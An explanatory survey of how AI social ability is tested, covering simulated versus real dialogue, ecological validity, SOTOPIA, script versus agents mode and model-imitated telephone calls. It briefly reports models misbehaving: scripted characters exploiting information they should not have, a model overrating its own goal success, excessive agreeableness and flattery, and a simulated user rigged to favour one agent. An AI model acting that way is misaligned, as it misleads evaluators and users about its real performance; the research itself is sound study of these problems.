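# Simulated and real conversation in tests of AI social ability

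## Simulated dialogue as a test, and what ecological validity means

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act well towards them. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reason to measure it because much of what the models do is talk with people. In many tests, the model talks with a second model that plays a person, and often a third model, called a model judge, scores the conversation in place of a human rater.

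Critics object that conversation between models lacks the slang, indirectness and gradual relationship-building of conversation between people, so a good score may not predict how well a model will do with a person. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025), which presents a test built from real chats, says that simulation misses authentic linguistic styles and relational dynamics, meaning the way closeness, power and trust between two speakers change as they talk. Evidence on this is fairly new. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce.

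### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to test social ability is with fixed questions. A tester writes a short scene and asks what one of the characters feels, or which of four replies would be best. Every model gets the same text, and the tester scores the answers against a key and can change one detail to see whether the answer changes. Such tests can be elaborate. For SocialMindChange, the benchmark in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026), researchers generated series of connected scenes, then checked that the dialogue fitted the characters' assigned mental states and that the multiple-choice options were realistic. But a model that picks "apologise" from a list gets no reply showing whether the apology worked.

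Simulated dialogue restores the back-and-forth of conversation. The tester writes a scenario and gives each speaker a role, and may add private goals and a limit on turns, as *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does. In an agent-to-agent simulation, language models play all the speakers. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer or user while the tester examines another model. Both methods let the tester choose the situation and repeat it, but neither includes a human conversation partner. The tester can instruct a model to play an impatient widower of 70, but how he writes then depends on the model.

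Authentic dialogue is conversation that people had for their own purposes, not for a study or an exam. It has real typos, real stakes and a history between the speakers. A tester can stop a recorded chat at an awkward moment and have the model write the next message. But once the model's message differs from the one the person sent, the rest of the chat no longer follows from it, and a rater has to guess how the other person would have reacted. The tester is also limited to the situations in the source.

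Researchers can get live responses by hiring people to talk with the model. This is much better than using a simulated partner, but the conversation is still not authentic, because someone paid to play an angry customer has not actually lost any money.

### Why researchers simulate

*SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that studies with people are costly, slow and hard to reproduce, and uses simulated users to compare 18 AI assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing. A simulated user can start fresh each time, whereas a human volunteer would learn from having the same conversation 18 times. A tester can also check whether rudeness matters by adding one sentence to the simulated user's instructions and changing nothing else. Engineers valued this control well before language models existed, and used simpler user simulators to test recommender systems and booking-style dialogue systems.

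Privacy is another reason. Huang and colleagues had to strip identifying details from their private chats and shorten the long ones, so even their authentic dialogues reached the models slightly altered. Public recordings are unrepresentative of ordinary conversation. For *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), researchers looked for real conversations among several people and found mostly government meetings and debates, and very few business meetings.

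A developer may also want to know how a model responds to a con artist, or to a user who mentions suicide. Such conversations are rare in ordinary logs, and it would be indefensible to hand a person in real distress to an untested chatbot. Without simulation, these cases would often go untested.

None of this shows that the results carry over to people. The difference between results with simulated people and results with real ones is called the sim-to-real gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured it for customer service. The paper still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models, but it warns that an agent's success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

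### Ecological validity

Critics of simulation often say that it lacks ecological validity, meaning roughly that the test conditions don't match the situations to which people apply the results. The term comes from psychology, where researchers disagree about what it means.

Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, complained that his field had become the study of "the strange behavior of children in strange situations with strange adults". Many colleagues thought the remedy was research in natural settings, and called any study done in one ecologically valid. Bronfenbrenner thought this unsound, and defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment that a study's subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By this definition, no setting is valid or invalid in itself. A laboratory is a good place to study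 how a small child behaves with its mother somewhere unfamiliar, but not what the family does at home. Huang and colleagues cite Bronfenbrenner when they claim higher ecological validity for their real chats, but their reason, that the chats come from authentic social settings, is closer to the view he rejected.

Under this definition, the subject's experience also matters. A language model's environment is the text it receives, so a partner who writes in tidy paragraphs changes that environment, even if the scenario is lifelike.

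Bronfenbrenner wrote that an investigator who uses a laboratory study to draw conclusions about behaviour elsewhere must show an empirical relation between the laboratory behaviour and similar activity in the other setting. The investigator must also allow for the two settings to differ in the pattern of behaviour as well as in its average level. In one of his examples, infants at home smiled at and reached for their fathers more than their mothers, but in the laboratory they did so more with their mothers. A researcher with only the laboratory data would have been wrong about which parent received more of this behaviour at home, and adjusting the averages would not have corrected the error.

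Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, would rather drop the term "ecological validity". Egon Brunswik, who introduced it in the 1940s, used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it indicates. Since then, they argue, it has come to cover stimuli, tasks, settings and results, mostly without a definition, and researchers use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. They describe a dispute from the end of the 19th century, when Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what, concretely, was unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues make the same complaint about "the real world", and advise researchers to specify what they are studying and in what context, such as attention while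 two people bake a cake.

Others defend the idea, if not every use of it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers use the term to tick a box for their own work or to attack other people's, but meanings shift over time without much harm. The entry considers the discussion useful when people say whether they are judging the setting, the stimuli or the responses. *Keep it real*, a 2020 defence of naturalistic experiments in neuroscience, revives another of Brunswik's points, that psychologists sample their subjects to generalise to a population but hand-pick the situations they put them in. A test-writer who invents a few dozen social scenarios for language models is also hand-picking situations.

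For tests of language models, the advice of Holleman and colleagues seems right and easy to follow. The question of whether simulated dialogue is ecologically valid has no answer, but researchers can answer a more specific one, such as whether scores with a simulated customer predict scores with paying customers of an online shop. "Ecological validity" can serve as shorthand for questions of that form.

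### Meaning more than the words

Many of the features critics find missing from simulated conversation belong to pragmatics, the study of how speakers convey and listeners infer meaning beyond the literal words.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagined asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hearing that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but may have implied that he is easily tempted or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice explains this by saying that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation, by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the moment requires. When a remark openly falls short, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. The speaker can withdraw such a meaning. In an example from the Stanford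 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Barb answers a question about whether she is going to a party with "I have to work", which normally means no, but she could add that she might get away early.

Politeness can explain such an indirect answer. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, described striking parallels in how speakers of different languages phrase things, and attributed them to politeness. In their theory, people protect face, the public self-image they want others to respect, and requests and refusals threaten it. Other scholars doubt that the scheme fits every culture. A University of Southampton teaching page, *Social interaction and face*, illustrates the choices with someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. The person can demand money outright, ask with an apology, or remark to nobody in particular, "Oh no, I'm out of cash", which hints at the request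 without requiring anyone to refuse it.

Listeners get things wrong, so speakers also check. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She echoes "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms. In their account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. This checking is called grounding, and people do only as much of it as their purpose requires. A caller taking down a telephone number has it repeated digit by digit, while friends gossiping leave much unchecked.

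An invented exchange illustrates all of this. Mira texts Tom, "some of us are going bowling friday, wanna come?" Tom replies, "we'll see lol".

Taken literally, Tom's answer means that the future will show what happens. Mira needed a yes or a no, so she looks for the reason he gave neither. Perhaps he does not know his Friday shifts yet and cannot promise to come. Perhaps he does not want to come, and a plain refusal would hurt her and make him look unfriendly. Politeness theorists call this kind of hint "off the record", and according to a course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, it lets the speaker deny what was implied. If Mira writes "fine, don't come", Tom can protest that he never said no.

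The "lol" may soften a refusal or be a habit, but it doesn't mean Tom is laughing. Mira can tell whether it softens a refusal only if she knows how he usually writes. She also needs to know other things the message doesn't contain: whether he has turned up after a "we'll see" before, whether they are close enough for him to refuse outright, and whether something went wrong last Friday. She can ask "is that a no?" and risk cornering him, or she can leave it, because a vague answer is good enough for bowling.

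A fixed question about this exchange would need a correct answer, and there may not be one if Tom hasn't decided what he wants. In an agent-to-agent simulation, the tester can write Tom's real wish into his instructions, but the two friends have no shared past unless someone writes that too.

### The critics' argument

Laid out in steps, the case against relying on simulated dialogue runs as follows.

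1. People use a model's score on a social test to predict how the model will behave with people.
2. That prediction needs a simulated partner that resembles people in whatever affects the outcome.
3. Simulated partners do not resemble people in those respects.
4. So the score does not support the prediction.

Step 1 is true of most such tests. An exception is a test of a model that will bargain or share out work with other models, because its partners in real use will also be models.

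Step 2 depends on the words "whatever affects the outcome". A simulated customer who never misspells "refund" differs from real customers, but this probably doesn't affect whether the refund goes through. One who volunteers the order number may make a hard task easy. Step 2 is also too strong, because a test can be useful without resembling what it predicts. A written theory test is nothing like driving, but a licensing office could rely on it if the marks tracked later accidents. Similarly, a tester who has shown that simulated scores track scores with people can use them even if the simulation doesn't closely resemble real conversation. Bronfenbrenner asked for this check, and without it a tester can rely only on resemblance.

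Step 3 is a matter of fact, and it can mean three different things.

Transcripts of simulated conversations can differ from those of real ones. This is the easiest claim to establish, though the answer depends on what a researcher counts. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* reports substantial differences between human and simulated talk in inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviours. But *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) labels each utterance by what it does, such as asking or agreeing, and finds that the overall mix in its simulated chats largely overlaps with that in a set of human ones. Differences in transcripts matter in themselves to anyone who wants to study human conversation through simulation, but for someone testing a model they are only a reason to investigate further.

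Scores from simulated dialogue can differ from scores with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested one agent, GPT-4o, on the same retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two of the simulated customers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result compares simulators with each other, and all the models in it are older than the leading ones of late 2026. Still, the two success rates cannot both match the rate with real customers. An error of this size matters to a company that will release a model only if it scores above a fixed threshold.

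It can also mean that the rankings differ, so that a different model looks best. Suppose two assistants score 80 and 70 with simulated users. If they score 65 and 55 with people, the simulation inflated both scores but ranked the assistants correctly. If they score 65 and 68, the simulated ranking was wrong. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately made a simulated user give kinder feedback to one chosen agent. The agents' scores and ranks shifted, and none of the four existing suites for checking simulators detected the favouritism. The experiment doesn't show how often such distortion happens unintentionally. More encouragingly, in *SimulatorArena*, simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Those tasks were tutoring and document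 writing, in which face and closeness probably matter less than they do between friends.

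## SOTOPIA, and what changes when one model writes both speakers

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released SOTOPIA in 2023, when most tests of social ability still used fixed questions. It includes conversations between friends, couples, relatives, acquaintances and strangers. Other researchers have since trained models on it, extended it and criticised it. Some of the same team also tested how much its results depend on each speaker seeing only its own information.

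### One episode: a phone for sale

An episode begins with a scene that both speakers can see. In one of SOTOPIA's 90 scenes, someone is selling a new Samsung Galaxy S8 phone for $650. The seller bought six for a company that turned out not to need them, and will accept a loss.

The program then picks two characters from a pool of 40. Here the seller is Zane Bennett, a 38-year-old graphic designer, and the buyer is Giselle Rousseau, a 21-year-old art student. Each character has a profile that includes a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. Friends, relatives and partners see all of each other's profiles except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

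Each character also has a goal. Giselle wants to pay $454 and Zane wants to get $610, and neither knows the other's figure. Their instructions describe a penalty for missing the target badly and a bonus for beating it.

The two then take turns, each time choosing to speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could usually finish by then.

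In one run, a person played Giselle and, apparently, GPT-4 played Zane. Giselle objected that a shop would charge about the same and give a warranty. Zane came down to $620 and added that this was "slightly above my target price", which revealed most of the goal he was supposed to keep private. Giselle then offered $400, because the phone might not be new and someone might have tampered with it.

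Afterwards GPT-4, the model judge, reads the whole episode and scores each character on seven dimensions. The last two columns of the table show how closely its scores followed human raters' scores, with 1 meaning that the two rose and fell exactly together.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge scores | Correlation when models played | Correlation when people played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
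| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the two ended on better or worse terms | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
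| Secret | −10 to 0 | Private information given away | 0.22 | not reported |

For Giselle, the final price would decide most of the goal score, and the hint that Zane's phones are dubious might lower her relationship score by a point. The overall score is the simple average of the seven scores. Their ranges differ, so they carry different weights. A character can lose 10 points for revealing a serious secret but at most 5 for ruining a friendship.

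### How well the judge agreed with people

Of the 235 crowd workers who tried to qualify as raters, 43 passed. They scored about 200 episodes using the same instructions as GPT-4, and agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-4's scores followed theirs closely on goals but poorly on secrets and social rules. Where the scores differed, GPT-4's were more often too high than too low.

GPT-4's scores were especially high compared with human ratings on believability, the dimension closest to the critics' complaint. GPT-4 gave Llama-2-70b, a model from Meta, an average of 8.10 out of 10, while the human raters gave it 4.28 on the smaller set of episodes they read. If other model judges are as lenient, stilted dialogue could have little effect on the scores in a test like this.

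The judge did better on goal completion. GPT-4 scored 7.62, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2 5.38 and MPT-30b, a weaker open model, 4.10. The human raters put the first three in the same order, so their ranking did not depend on GPT-4 judging itself. Llama-2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several fixed-question tests of language understanding, but in conversation it often broke character or failed to answer. This counts in favour of simulation, although all four models are now several generations old.

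### GPT-4 and human players

Zhou and colleagues also had people take part in the simulation, using the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4, a set they called SOTOPIA-hard. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for goal completion, compared with 5.95 for people who played with it and 6.15 for people who played with each other. When human raters replaced the judge, GPT-4 averaged 5.25, people who played with it 6.53, and people who played with each other 6.05. In the human ratings, only the people paired with GPT-4 did significantly better than it. The researchers picked scenes that were hard for GPT-4, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary scenes.

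GPT-4 and people differed more clearly in their transcripts than in their scores. GPT-4 used 45.5 words a turn, compared with 16.8 for people. It would restate what its partner had just said before answering, whereas people usually just answered. As the buyer in the phone sale, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its own target of $454, so any haggling pushed the price above that target. People opened at $400 and often settled below $454.

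None of this lowered GPT-4's believability ratings. The judge gave the model 9.25 and people 9.15 or 9.10, even though the judge's instructions included checking for needless repetition and excessive politeness. The human raters also saw no real difference.

The people were playing characters too, so the study doesn't show how well they or GPT-4 would do in a real sale.

### Script mode and agents mode

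In SOTOPIA, two models talk and each sees only its own side. Many other researchers have used a shortcut, in which one model writes the whole conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of this shortcut using SOTOPIA's scenes and characters.

SOTOPIA's usual arrangement is called agents mode. In script mode, one model is given both characters' goals and secrets and writes all the turns in one pass. The main difference is that agents mode has information asymmetry, meaning each speaker knows things the other does not, as in nearly all human conversation. In script mode, the model has to simulate this asymmetry.

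The researchers added an intermediate version called mindreaders mode, in which two models take turns but each can read the other's goal and secrets. They ran 450 conversations in each mode with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. GPT-4 then scored goal completion out of 10.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
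| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Script mode raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.49 points and Mixtral's by 0.91. Access to the other character's private information accounts for nearly all of Mixtral's gain but only a third of GPT-3.5's, so something else must also matter. The prompts may be one cause, because the researchers told the agents that they could leave if they were uncomfortable, bored or out of patience, but gave the scriptwriter no such reasons. Generating many turns at once may be another, and a study of meetings and debates examines that effect directly.

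The choice of mode also affected the comparison between the two models. Mixtral led GPT-3.5 by half a point in agents mode, but the two were level in script mode.

Nine graduate students judged naturalness by reading pairs of conversations, one from each mode, and choosing the one that sounded more like two people talking in that situation. They preferred the scripts (p < 0.001). The agents' conversations were wordy and repetitive.

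In a scene about a road trip, Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. When one model writes both speakers, Naomi yawns and Lena notices. When two models take turns, Naomi explains in full sentences that she has been driving for five hours and would like a break, and Lena replies that she understands. The yawn is much closer to the off-record hints that Brown and Levinson described.

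Adding examples of casual phrasing to the prompt made GPT-4 sound more natural in almost all cases, but this did not work reliably with other models.

### Why the scripts scored so well

Some of the scripts' high scores came from cheating. In one scene, two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, must find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of five friends and instructions not to simply list the names. Their mutual friend is Jacob, who likes shooting and works at Maxim Integrated.

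In the script, after some small talk, Donovan asks, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?" Donovan had five names to choose from and no reason to pick that one, but the model writing his lines had access to both lists. Across all conversations of this kind, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through in script mode and 39% in agents mode.

Other evidence suggests that models have trouble setting aside information a character doesn't have. *DIAMONDs* (2025) tests models on conversations in which some participants miss part of the information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80% of questions correctly when it could use everything in the text, but only 55% when it had to answer from one participant's point of view.

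The scripted characters also agreed too readily. In scenes where one character sells something to the other, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of conversations in agents mode. With target prices as far apart as $454 and $610, many real buyers and sellers would presumably give up. But Zhou and colleagues had no figure for how often people close these sales, and 30% may be too low.

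### Training a model on scripts

Since the scripts sounded more natural, the researchers tested whether a model could learn from them. GPT-3.5 wrote scripts for 269 new scenes, with several pairs of characters in each, which yielded 1,252 usable conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on these conversations and tested it again in agents mode.

Its style improved a lot. It now used 15 words a turn, close to the 16.8 that human players used in 2023, although they played different scenes. The student raters no longer showed a significant preference for scripts over its conversations (p = 0.07).

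The model's goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. It improved a lot in the sales scenes, where the share of conversations ending in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. The researchers think it had learned to be agreeable rather than to bargain. It barely improved in the scenes about mutual friends. Like the scripts, it named a friend early, which works only for a writer who has seen both speakers' lists of friends. In one conversation, Donovan asks about Chris and then Demetrius without finding a mutual friend. A developer who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the model had become more socially skilled.

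These experiments show that the way researchers build a simulation changes both the transcripts and the scores. They don't show that agents mode is closer to human conversation. As in real conversation, neither speaker in agents mode can read the other's mind, which is an important similarity, but the raters found the wording less natural. The raters relied on their own sense of how people talk, and the researchers did not compare either mode with recorded human conversation. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison using the leading models of late 2026.

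Readers of other papers may not know which mode produced the dialogue. *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, did not state how it generated its conversations. Zhou and colleagues had to read its code, and found that an early version used something like script mode. They suggest that researchers publish a "simulation card" that states such choices.

Some later papers explicitly distinguish the two methods. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses separate models to play the customer and the agent, and its instructions forbid scripting the whole dialogue in one pass. *SPASM* (2026) proves that separate generation is more flexible, since it can imitate one-pass writing by giving both roles the same settings. It adds that this flexibility doesn't by itself mean better dialogue, which would need a separate test.

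Using a separate model for each speaker also causes problems. *Echoing* (2025) examines identity failures, in which models that talk to each other stop acting as the party they are meant to represent. It covers models up to GPT-5.

### Film scenes and branching stories

Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) took the scenes for their test, *AgentSense*, from film and television screenplays because they thought that scenes invented from scratch covered too narrow a range. Each model sees only the background and its own goals and private information, and improvises the rest, so the use of screenplays is unrelated to script mode.

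GPT-4o turned the screenplays into 245 templates and replaced the details that would identify a film. The researchers filled each template with five different casts to make 1,225 scenes. A scene can have more than two characters, each character can have several goals, and they speak in random order. After each scene, three judge models decide whether each character achieved each goal, and the characters answer multiple-choice questions about one another's private information.

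The judges are needed because a model can overrate itself. Mistral-7b, a small open model, achieved 95% of its goals by its own rating but 82% by the judges' majority vote. Many of the questions about private information can also be answered without the conversation. GPT-4o answered 77% of them correctly after the conversations, but on a sample of 100 it got 62% right from the background alone. The scenes are more varied than SOTOPIA's but no more authentic, because a screenplay is also invented dialogue.

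*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses branching stories instead of a simulated partner. Hired screenwriters wrote 153 stories, and the model plays the hero in each. At each fork, the model chooses the hero's line, usually from two options, and its choice determines which scene comes next and eventually whether the hero succeeds. An average story has nine or ten plot lines, of which only one or two end in success.

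Because the text is fixed, everyone who takes the test faces the same characters. Twenty graduate students who played a sample of the stories scored, on average, 24 percentage points higher than the best of 19 models in Chinese and 17 points higher in English. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, tended to choose kind and positive lines even when those lines led to failure, which resembles the agreeableness of the scripts. But a player in SocialEval never writes a line, so the test would not detect a model that uses 45 words where a person would use 17. Like SOTOPIA and AgentSense, SocialEval also lacks the authentic dialogue that Huang and colleagues ask for.

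### SOTOPIA since 2023

Researchers now use SOTOPIA for training as much as for testing. *SocialVeil* (2026) describes three extensions. SOTOPIA-π trains agents through imitation and practice with rewards, LIFELONG-SOTOPIA connects episodes through memory, and SOTOPIA-RL gives finer-grained rewards during a conversation. SocialVeil itself adds communication barriers between the speakers. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses a method from game theory to work out how much each utterance contributed to the result. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) tests how well agents adapt when the cultural setting changes.

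Some of this work addresses weaknesses in the original. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) counts the length of a conversation against the agent. It also bases its margins of error on the number of different scenes rather than cases. The full test has 450 cases but only 90 scenes, and the paper's version of SOTOPIA-hard has 70 cases but only 14 scenes, so results on the hard set are less certain than they may look.

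Overall scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists financial benefits on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of the original −5 to 5, which changes the range of the average.

The choice of partner is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a strong model performs worse with a weak partner. In one conversation, GPT-4 kept asking Llama-2 whether it knew certain people but never got an answer, and both models failed. Figures in *SocialRL* (2026) suggest that the partner can also change which model looks best.

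Four agents tested on SOTOPIA-hard were all made from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by different training methods. They talked with two partners, neither of them a person. When the partner was also Qwen2.5-7B, the agent trained with SOTOPIA-RL came first with a goal score of 6.92, and one trained by simple imitation came third with 5.17. When the partner was GPT-5.5, the imitation-trained agent came first with 5.11 and the SOTOPIA-RL agent fell to third with 4.34. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but the SOTOPIA-RL agent's lead clearly disappeared. A tester who used only the small partner would have picked an agent with no advantage when talking with the stronger one.

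Newer models have not solved the judging problem either. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare pairs of replies to social scenes and say which was better, or whether both were good or both poor. On 152 of these comparisons, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with a panel of human experts 44% and 45% of the time, while individual human annotators agreed with the panel 84% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 correlations, because they concern single replies and a choice between four verdicts, but they suggest that a model judge is a poor substitute for people on questions like these. Recruiting and training the human annotators cost $132,400.

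## Telephone calls: human transcripts and model imitations compared

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) compared 200 human telephone calls with six sets of 200 imitations written by four language models, to find out whether the transcripts differ and whether readers can tell them apart. Neither of the SOTOPIA studies compared its dialogues with recordings of people talking. Nobody in the telephone study scored the speakers' social skill, so it provides no evidence about test scores or rankings. All four models are several generations older than the leading ones of late 2026.

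### The calls and the imitations

The human calls come from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,500 telephone conversations from the early 1990s. The organisers paired strangers by background and region and gave each pair a topic, such as food and cooking. Some callers worked for the same company, Texas Instruments, and found they already knew each other.

People made the Switchboard calls for a study, so they are not quite authentic dialogue. They are also tidier than many private calls. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, contrasts them with CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives, who interrupt each other and change topic suddenly more often. Switchboard should therefore be fairly easy to imitate, since a model doesn't have to invent a shared past for the speakers.

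For each imitation, the researchers gave a model the topic of a real call and the gender, age and education of the two callers. In the basic prompt, they told the model to act like the person described, on the phone with a stranger, and to make the call last 50 turns. GPT-4's first calls had minimal openings and closings and few words like "uh-huh", so the researchers also wrote a detailed prompt. In it, they asked for greetings, small talk and a polite ending, and for "oh", "uh-huh" and "okay" to make the call sound natural.

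GPT-4 produced one set with each prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced one set with the detailed prompt and another with a "varied" prompt, which replaced the request for small words with an instruction to vary its response format. Vicuna, a small open model trained on chats, and Wayfarer, a larger one trained on role-play, used the detailed prompt.

GPT-4 and Claude wrote the calls one turn at a time. Each request gave the model the call so far and a description of the next speaker. Vicuna and Wayfarer could not follow this procedure, so they wrote each call all at once, much like script mode in the SOTOPIA work. Any difference between these two models and the others could therefore come from either the model or the method.

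### Linguistic alignment

People in conversation tend to reuse each other's words, grammar and meanings. Researchers call this linguistic alignment. Suppose one caller says "my sister bakes her own bread". The reply "my sister buys her bread" repeats some of the words (lexical alignment) and much of the grammar (syntactic alignment). The reply "I make all my loaves at home" shares hardly any words but is close in meaning (conceptual alignment).

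Mayor and colleagues measured all three with a program called ALIGN, which compares each turn with the next. Its lexical score reflects shared runs of one to three words, and its syntactic score reflects shared grammatical patterns across two or three words. The conceptual score measures how close the two turns are in meaning. The program ignores turns of fewer than three words, such as "uh-huh". The researchers scored ten successive pairs of turns after the callers reached their topic, and compared the first five pairs with the next five. The table gives the average for each set of five.

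| Calls | Words per turn | Conceptual alignment | Syntactic alignment | Lexical alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 0.57, then 0.55 | 0.16, then 0.14 | 0.03, then 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 0.80, then 0.83 | 0.28, then 0.33 | 0.08, then 0.10 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 56 | 0.78, then 0.81 | 0.30, then 0.35 | 0.04, then 0.04 |
| Claude, varied prompt | 84 | 0.83, then 0.85 | 0.36, then 0.40 | 0.04, then 0.04 |
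| Claude, detailed prompt | 78 | 0.84, then 0.86 | 0.34, then 0.37 | 0.05, then 0.06 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.57, then 0.55 | 0.14, then 0.15 | 0.05, then 0.04 |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.62, then 0.61 | 0.18, then 0.17 | 0.03, then 0.02 |

In the GPT-4 and Claude calls, the two speakers resembled each other far more than human callers did. They also grew more alike in grammar and meaning as the call went on, while human callers did not. Mayor and colleagues think an exaggerated preference for agreement may be the cause. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%.

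Turn length may also have affected the scores, because two turns of 80 words have more chances to share a pattern than two turns of 14, and the statistical comparison did not adjust for length. Vicuna and Wayfarer, which wrote turns of nearly human length, also had nearly human scores. Another possible cause is that the same model wrote both speakers, who would sound alike even if neither adapted to the other, though that alone would not explain why the resemblance grew.

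### "Oh", "uh-huh" and "okay"

Callers use small words to manage a conversation. "Oh" usually signals a change in the speaker's mind, such as learning or remembering something. "Uh-huh" shows that the listener understands and doesn't want to take over. "Okay" often marks a move from one part of the call to the next, such as from greetings to the topic. All three help with grounding, or checking understanding.

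The next table shows how often each word occurred per 100 words, between the start of the topic and the start of the closing.

| Calls | "Oh" | "Uh-huh" | "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.57 | 1.03 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Claude, varied prompt | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Claude, detailed prompt | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
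| Vicuna | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Wayfarer | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The detailed prompt asked for all three words, but it reliably produced only "oh". Claude began 77% of its turns in that set with "oh", while human callers used the word about once every 12 turns. The rates for "oh" can therefore mislead, because Claude's 0.68 is close to the human 0.57.

The models also used the words differently. A human "uh-huh" is often the whole turn, inviting the other person to go on, but the models often went on to write a full turn after it. People mostly used "okay" to help organise the call, while the models used it as an adjective, as in "it's okay to change their mind".

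### Openings and closings

Human callers took 12 turns on average to reach their topic, compared with 4 to 10 for the models. Only 52 of the human calls had a fully transcribed opening, so the human figures for openings are less certain than the others.

The models' openings were more uniform than the human ones. Fewer than 30% of human openings included "how are you", but nearly all the models' openings did. "Nice to meet you" occurred in 23% of human openings and in more than 80% of those that models wrote with extra instructions. No speaker in GPT-4's openings with the basic prompt asked where the other person was calling from, but a speaker always did when models were instructed to include the question. Somebody said "okay" (or "all right") in nearly all the human openings but almost none of the imitations.

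The models' goodbyes also lacked "okay", which occurred in 83% of human closings. Ending a call can seem rude because it may suggest that one person has had enough of the other. Callers can exchange "okay"s to agree that they are both ready to stop, without either having to say so.

The simulated callers expressed pleasure at the conversation about as often as real ones did, but much more effusively. They also often made appointments to talk again or meet, whereas real people who say "see you soon" to a stranger rarely mean it. The detailed prompt may have encouraged these appointments, because it suggested mentioning future contact. With the basic prompt, only 136 of GPT-4's 193 usable calls had a closing.

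### Could readers tell them apart?

In a second study, 741 people each read a four-turn snippet and judged whether it came from humans or bots. Another 340 people each read an excerpt of at least 400 words and could earn a pound for a correct answer.

Readers could not reliably tell the snippets apart. They judged 44% of the human snippets and 38% of the imitations to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were especially likely to misjudge the openings of real calls, which they judged human only 29% of the time. This may be because strangers greeting each other for a study sound formulaic.

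Longer excerpts made the difference clearer. Readers judged excerpts from human transcripts to be human 64% of the time and imitations 29% of the time. Among the imitations, the rate was 48% for Claude with the varied prompt, 35% and 32% for GPT-4's two sets, 24% for Claude with the detailed prompt, 18% for Vicuna and 16% for Wayfarer.

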